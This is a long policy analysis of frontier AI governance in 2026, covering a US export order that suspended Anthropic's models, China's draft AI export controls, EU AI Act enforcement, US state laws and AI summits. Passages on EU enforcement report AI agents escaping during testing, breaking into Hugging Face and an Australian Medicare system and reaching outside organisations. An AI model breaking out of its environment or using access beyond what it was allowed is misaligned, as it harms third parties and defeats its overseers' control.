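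The letter applied to every destination and to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's non-citizen staff, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would have needed a licence to keep working on the models.

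Anthropic could have tried to block only foreigners, but an online service doesn't normally know its users' nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for all customers that night to make sure it complied with the order, so Americans lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check nationality.

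Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. By the end of the month the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. Lutnick then withdrew the controls. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new BIS evaluation of "diversion risks". Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

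OpenAI restricted its next release without any known formal order. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### The legal basis and the effect on allies

In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The EAR, which also contain the chip rules, already restrict exports to such users. They let Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter if the department sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those users.

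Mayer Brown describes the extension of export controls to models, and to providing access to them, as unprecedented. When a customer asks Fable a question, the customer receives an answer, and the model's weights stay on the server. BIS had long held that renting out computing capacity over a network was not an export. Lawyers had little to work with at first because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, the government had not published the letter.

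The power has few procedural limits. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the EAR, exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

Allies were not exempt, so a bank in Osaka and a hospital in Manchester lost access along with everyone else, although the stated worry concerned intelligence services in a few countries. The GPT-5.6 launch was even narrower at first and appeared to include only a small set of US companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). If early access helps defenders patch their systems, a launch like this protects American infrastructure first. Foreign hospitals run much of the same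 software and will get some of the patches, but they have to wait to use the model on their own systems. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the June events as a question of AI sovereignty for countries that rely on American models.

### Whether this is licensing

Critics of the order argue that it created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, predicted this when Trump signed the order, and by 26 June it considered the prediction confirmed. The Center for American Progress, which is well to its left, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A company that skips the voluntary review now knows that Commerce can halt its product after launch.

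Anthropic legally needed a licence to serve foreigners, and in practice it could not serve Americans without one. The administration can reply, correctly as a matter of law, that Section 3 rules out mandatory licensing and that Commerce used a power older than the order, but this makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to cooperate.

Companies have strong reasons to volunteer for review before launch, even though it could take longer than the ban on Anthropic's models did. The framework allows the government up to 30 days before a model reaches trusted partners, while Anthropic lost 19. But Anthropic did not know on 12 June whether the ban would last a week or a year, and it had to cut off customers who had already started using the models. A review before launch can also overlap with a company's own testing, in which case it may delay the release very little.

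Some critics object more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. An ordinary licensing system would publish its criteria and give applicants a deadline and a way to appeal, but in this case there was no published test that a company could have passed beforehand. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy", and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the order as a continuation of Trump's preference for broad executive discretion.

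Transformer also suspects that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. The government restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which makes it less likely that punishment was the only motive, since OpenAI was not part of that dispute. But the dispute may still have affected how harshly the government treated Anthropic. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political one, and neither could a foreign government asked to match the restriction.

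Stratfor is concerned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The effect so far looks modest. If American models are six months ahead of Chinese open-weight models, a 19-day delay uses up about a tenth of that lead, and a full 30-day review about a sixth. If the lead is only four months, a 30-day review uses up a quarter of it, which a government would find harder to justify unless the review made the model noticeably safer.

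### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document on safety titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball uses this title in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but Mascellino (2026) calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

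It describes four layers of control inside each company. The developer monitors its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as intended) and ensures they do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the problems they find get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

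The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to accidents like the Medicare breach, which a review before release would probably have missed. Export controls did not prevent that breach either, because they restricted who could use a model, and the user in this case was the model's own developer. The breach took place on 19 June, while Commerce was barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models.

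The Joint Commitment has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The document says governments might eventually turn its measures into law, but Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. For now, an auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the company's board and has no new legal duty to tell a regulator or an affected country.

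Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks. The courts may apply some pressure, since OpenAI faces a class action in California over its agent's breach of Hugging Face. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the document in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions unanswered. It does give critics a standard to hold the companies to, since any company without an outside auditor in a year's time will have visibly broken its commitment.

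### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

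Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the prohibited list includes the core technology of models trained on China's most sensitive data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It also includes AI technology for generating malicious code. The restricted list includes AI for finding software vulnerabilities, which is useful to both attackers and defenders.

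A Chinese magazine article by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds for restricted models. The core technology of a model needs a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The parameter test can cover models that the compute test would not, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the rule would still cover the model because of its size. The ranking test adjusts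 as the frontier advances, so it isn't weakened when training needs less compute, though different rankings may have different top tens.

Separate tests apply to agents. One covers systems that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, subject to limits on speed and consistency. Another covers agents that can work with at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90% of the time.

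The draft controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. They would also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The table shows how the draft would apply to four leading models, using the article's figures.

| Model | Parameters | Position under the draft |
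|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Closed, so transferring its core technology abroad needs a licence |
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion | The open version is exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | The open version is exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranks in the top ten, but exempt because its weights are public |

This is nearly the opposite of what reducing cross-border risk would require. A foreign bank would need Chinese approval to get a private copy of ERNIE, while anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and remove the safeguards. This is because the draft mainly protects Chinese technology from foreign acquirers. According to 荣, it restricts the sale or licensing of intellectual property abroad, foreign takeovers, and the installation of unpublished models on foreign servers.

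Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, shows why Beijing wanted such rules. It developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. China's investment regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. China was therefore able to undo an American company's purchase of a Singapore-based one, although it took about eight months.

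The draft also has a safety purpose. The commerce ministry partly justified it by the danger of AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, but the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some future releases would need approval first. If so, Beijing could stop a dangerous open-weight model before anyone outside China had downloaded it. The draft does not go as far as the limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne.

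Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the new prohibitions and licence requirements take effect only once the ministries issue a final catalogue. Since 16 October, however, exporters have had to register certain technology transfers before making them.

### How far national control reaches

The main advantage of these powers is speed. Commerce cut off customers worldwide from two frontier models within hours, without a new statute or an agreement with another country. It could do so because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and had a great deal to lose by disobeying. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the same letter would have stopped the company from distributing them further but would not have affected copies already downloaded.

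The letter had no effect on Chinese developers either. At most, it could give defenders the few months those developers need to catch up, and perhaps less if the release of Fable had shown competitors what to aim for. The United States can put pressure on foreign developers through chip controls and sanctions, but it cannot order them to withdraw a model. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported resistance to these sanctions.

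The two governments also restrict different things. In June the United States cut off access through APIs, which China's draft does not restrict. The draft's rules on technology transfer would not stop a Chinese company from continuing to offer customers abroad API access to a model with strong hacking abilities. A third country gets protection only where its interests match those of Washington or Beijing, and it has no formal say in either decision.

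Both governments now have some legal means of holding back a model, which they would need to carry out any agreement on releases. They do not yet share a test for which models to hold back. American developers could measure their models against China's published numbers, but Chinese developers cannot use the NSA's benchmark because it is secret. The secrecy is understandable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help people build better hacking tools.

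## The European Union's AI Act and technical standards

The European Union (EU) has few AI developers of its own, the best known being Mistral AI in France, so its influence over American and Chinese developers depends on how much they value its customers. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes safety duties a condition of selling AI in a market of about 450 million people. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

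A foreign developer can escape these duties by not selling in the EU, so the EU's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving. Suppose an American company has annual revenue of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU, and compliance would cost it €100 million. It would probably comply. The largest possible fine under the rules for AI models is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for this company. A company that makes less than 3% of its sales in the EU might prefer to leave, because one such fine would exceed its annual revenue there. The rules also have little effect on a model that nobody sells in the EU, even though people elsewhere could use it to attack European hospitals.

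### The compute threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

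Developers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. At that size, the model would have stayed below the threshold only if Meta had trained it on fewer than about 4.1 trillion tokens.

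| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Invented model with 2 trillion parameters | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |

The invented model is the one that China's draft export controls would cover because of its size. It would narrowly escape the European presumption.

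The formula can understate the total because it covers only the main pass over the training data. The Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The formula also omits training by trial and error, which developers now do a lot of.

The Act can adjust in two ways as models need less compute to reach the same ability. The Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria for designation include test results, the number of users and access to tools. The Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but it must notify the Commission first.

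### Four duties and a voluntary code

*Article 55* of the Act gives providers of these models four further duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from developing the model.
- Report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
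- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The duties to evaluate models, assess and mitigate their risks, and keep them secure may also benefit people outside Europe, because a developer usually tests and secures the same model for everyone. The duty to report incidents helps them less. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU, under confidentiality rules. A government outside the EU, such as Australia's, would have no right to see them.

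Words such as "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways, so the EU also commissioned a Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

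Under the safety chapter, a company first sets out how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. For each model, it then identifies possible harms, tests for them and compares the results with its limits. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Every signatory must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model at release.

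The Code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for some other harms. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, took 29 days to notify Australia after its security team recorded the Medicare breach. If the agent had broken into a European health portal, and the Code had applied to the model, OpenAI would probably have had five days to report it.

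The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025).

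Without signing the Code, Meta must still obey the Act and design its own proof of compliance, which the European Commission will assess. Signatories can point to the Code, and the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore has practical value, but only a European harmonised standard can create a legal presumption that a company complies.

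### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code. Finally, it can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

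Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine companies for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In them, it asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

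The first serious cases concern AI agents that escaped during testing. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. The Office's formal questions covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

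In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

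An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers such accidents. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of these limits, and lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office's powers extend to such research. However, Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

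The Commission's argument is stronger if the escaped model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe, because the provider then had duties that covered the model's development as well as its use. The argument is weaker for a model that OpenAI or Anthropic never offered to European customers.

A separate exemption covers some models that a company uses only for internal processes. It does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But this limit helps regulators only if the model has some link to the EU market. An American developer could use its strongest model in California for months, perhaps to write code for the next one, before having to show that the model met European rules. This gap is serious because the Medicare agent ran on an internal model.

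The AI Office also has few people for the work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. It also has an advisory panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to dangerous models, and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

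Most of the evidence still comes from the companies. An open letter organised by The Future Society and two other groups, which Uuk summarises, urges the EU to develop its own means of checking the compute and test results that providers report. A regulator can easily recalculate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, but it also has to check whether the company reported the right number of tokens.

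### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mostly delays rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff or banks decide on loans. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that companies would have had to prove compliance before the technical standards for testing it were finished. Industry and some member states had pressed for more time.

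| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels from systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

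The Omnibus therefore left the rules for frontier models intact. It also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as an OpenAI chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. This adds to the Office's work, but it avoids splitting responsibility for one company among 27 countries. Member states were already behind schedule. The deadline for telling the Commission which body would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had done so, according to Yicai.

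One part of the Omnibus made the Act stricter by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had previously relied on the Digital Services Act for such cases. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that in January the Commission opened an investigation into X under that law, over images made with its Grok tool.

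### How standards turn duties into tests

The Act tells a provider to evaluate its model but does not give a pass mark or a procedure. Technical standards can supply both.

The details of a test procedure can greatly change the result. Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, the model will solve about 20. With ten independent attempts per task, its chance of solving a given task at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so it will solve about 89. Two honest laboratories could therefore report scores of 20 and 89 for the same model. A law that restricted models scoring above 50 would be meaningless unless it also specified the number of attempts.

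Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. CENELEC covers electrical technology and CEN covers most other fields. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has been working since 2023 on standards requested by the Commission. The national bodies send experts, many of whom work for technology companies or consultancies, to try to agree on a draft. The national bodies then comment and vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

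This process suits products such as electrical plugs better than AI. The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025. But the experts, most of whom have other jobs, had to reach agreement across dozens of countries and had little established practice to draw on for subjects such as protecting fundamental rights. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish some delayed drafts and to skip a final vote where possible. Faster drafting gives countries and civil society groups less time to object, which matters when the text will define what a legal duty means.

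The Commission's 2023 request for standards concerned high-risk systems, so frontier models are still under the Code of Practice. The Code is easier to update than a formal standard but does not give companies the same legal protection.

Outside Europe, the main forum for AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which American and Chinese experts take part. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023. It requires an organisation to manage AI by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records, auditing itself and correcting faults. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

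An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence of orderly management. The standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability, so a company could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model. Certification also doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act.

A shared testing standard could save a lot of work. Suppose five countries each require a two-month evaluation with a different method. A developer would need ten months to complete them one after another, or five teams working in parallel. If the countries agreed on one method and a way to approve laboratories, each could accept the same two-month report. Their laws could still differ, so one country could ban a model that scored 60 while another allowed it with extra monitoring. World Trade Organization rules already encourage this, because they generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant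 international standards where these exist.

The hard part is trusting the laboratory. A European regulator might hesitate to accept a report from a Chinese tester, and a Chinese regulator might hesitate to accept one from a European tester, even if both testers had used the same method. Government testing institutes are working together on methods, which could help, but a regulator also needs to know that the tester had full access to the model and no incentive to report overly favorable results.

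### Whether European rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules influence conduct elsewhere. Companies may apply the rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two, or other governments may copy them. Bradford's conditions for companies to apply the rules worldwide include a large market, a capable regulator and a product that the company cannot easily divide by region.

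Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. A developer trains a model once, so an evaluation it does for EU regulators also covers the model it sells in Brazil. The same is true of the security that protects the weights. But a developer can easily decide which countries get access, and when. It can also label AI-generated images for European users and leave them unlabeled elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that the Act has changed companies' conduct. American companies have given the AI Office documents about their models and safety practices, and the largest of them except Meta have signed at least the Code's safety chapter. It is harder to tell whether they test more carefully than they would have without the Act, because several had published their own safety frameworks by 2024, before the model duties applied, and the Code builds partly on those. There is no well-known case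 of a developer withdrawing or redesigning a model worldwide because of the Act, which would be much stronger evidence.

The evidence on whether other countries have copied the European law is also mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles it in its rules for high-impact uses, labelling duties and requirement that large foreign companies appoint a local representative. But the Korean compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk categories similar to Europe's. Other governments have signed the AI convention of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU.

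### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach it. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, explain how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

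California's SB 53 is clearer than the European law about models used only inside a company. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. But the law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control by itself counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so California would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach.

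New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, goes further on verification by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

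Like the European Code, these laws call for frameworks and incident reports, but this is weak evidence that the states copied it, because American companies already had such frameworks and the state laws are much narrower than the Act. They mainly require a developer to publish its plans and follow them, while the Act requires it to reduce systemic risks whatever its plans contain. California's penalties are also much smaller, at most $1 million per violation, while the company in the earlier example could owe €600 million in Europe.

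California has the further advantage that most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, so its attorney general can sue them in local courts, and the employees most likely to notice a problem live in the state. A developer can also stop selling in Europe more easily than it can move its laboratory out of San Francisco. But the state laws are politically vulnerable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

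### Late releases and pressure from Washington

Companies have often launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after talks with Ireland's privacy regulator. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in most of the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released that April, did not allow companies or individuals based in the EU to use them directly.

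These cases are poor evidence about the AI Act's model rules, which did not yet apply. Privacy law was the main issue for Bard, and companies do not always explain a delay. But the cases show that a developer can respond to a strict European rule by launching somewhere else first. European users may then avoid a faulty product for a few months, while everyone else gets it unchanged. A licence that excludes Europeans also does not prevent people in Europe from downloading open weights.

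The US government has opposed European enforcement more directly. It criticised the Code of Practice when the Commission approved it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Soares reported that in July 2026, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The most obvious targets of a fine under the model rules are also American. The Commission may therefore have to weigh each case against the risk of new tariffs, which a purely domestic regulator would not have to do.

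Enforcement of the AI Act could be slow and still be effective. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but fined none of them in the first year. Christoph says the investigations alone persuaded platforms to take the rules more seriously. AI developers might respond the same way, although Chinese open-weight models now take less than a year to catch up with the American frontier.

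European leaders also renewed their push for global AI rules after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and will probably happen again.

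## AI summits and company safety pledges

Governments asked frontier developers for voluntary promises well before the EU could enforce any duties on them. Since 2023 they have done so mainly at international AI summits, where governments sign political declarations and companies make pledges. Companies in Beijing and San Francisco can sign the same pledge without waiting for either country to pass a law. But a summit pledge carries no penalty of its own, so its effect depends on whether anyone notices a breach and cares about it.

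### Four summits, from Bletchley Park to Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The encyclopedia article *AI Action Summit* reports that representatives of 29 governments attended the Bletchley summit, along with executives from only a handful of companies. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work on the risks together.

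The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises. The leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States but not China, signed the main text, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). According to the UK government, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their proposals were due by the next summit, in France.

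Governments and companies had expected to define red lines for AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to TVC News, but France gave the summit a different purpose. The hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in France. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

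The AI Action Summit in Paris produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. They objected for opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported, while a British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security.

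India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 and focused mostly on access and development. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which supported secure and trustworthy AI but set no limits. Several developers separately promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

| Summit | Governments that signed | United States | China |
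|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 countries (ministers) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

More governments joined the summits as the commitments in the summit texts became weaker. The 27 countries that promised shared thresholds in Seoul never produced them, and most developers still have only the thresholds they set themselves.

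Company executives now regularly attend AI summits. In June 2026, G7 leaders had a working lunch in Évian with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders' declarations did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers.

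### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records later additions that brought the total to 20, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, sets out what the framework should contain. The company must name thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless it can reduce the risk enough. It must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of them, and check how close its models are to reaching them. If it can't keep the risk below a threshold,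 it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

This last promise is stronger than anything in the American state laws, because it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own threshold, designs the test and judges the result. Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerable if it gave a beginner "substantial" help in making a pathogen, and testers find that beginners complete 40% of the steps with the model and 25% without it. The commitments allow the company to call this help substantial and stop, or to call it modest and continue.

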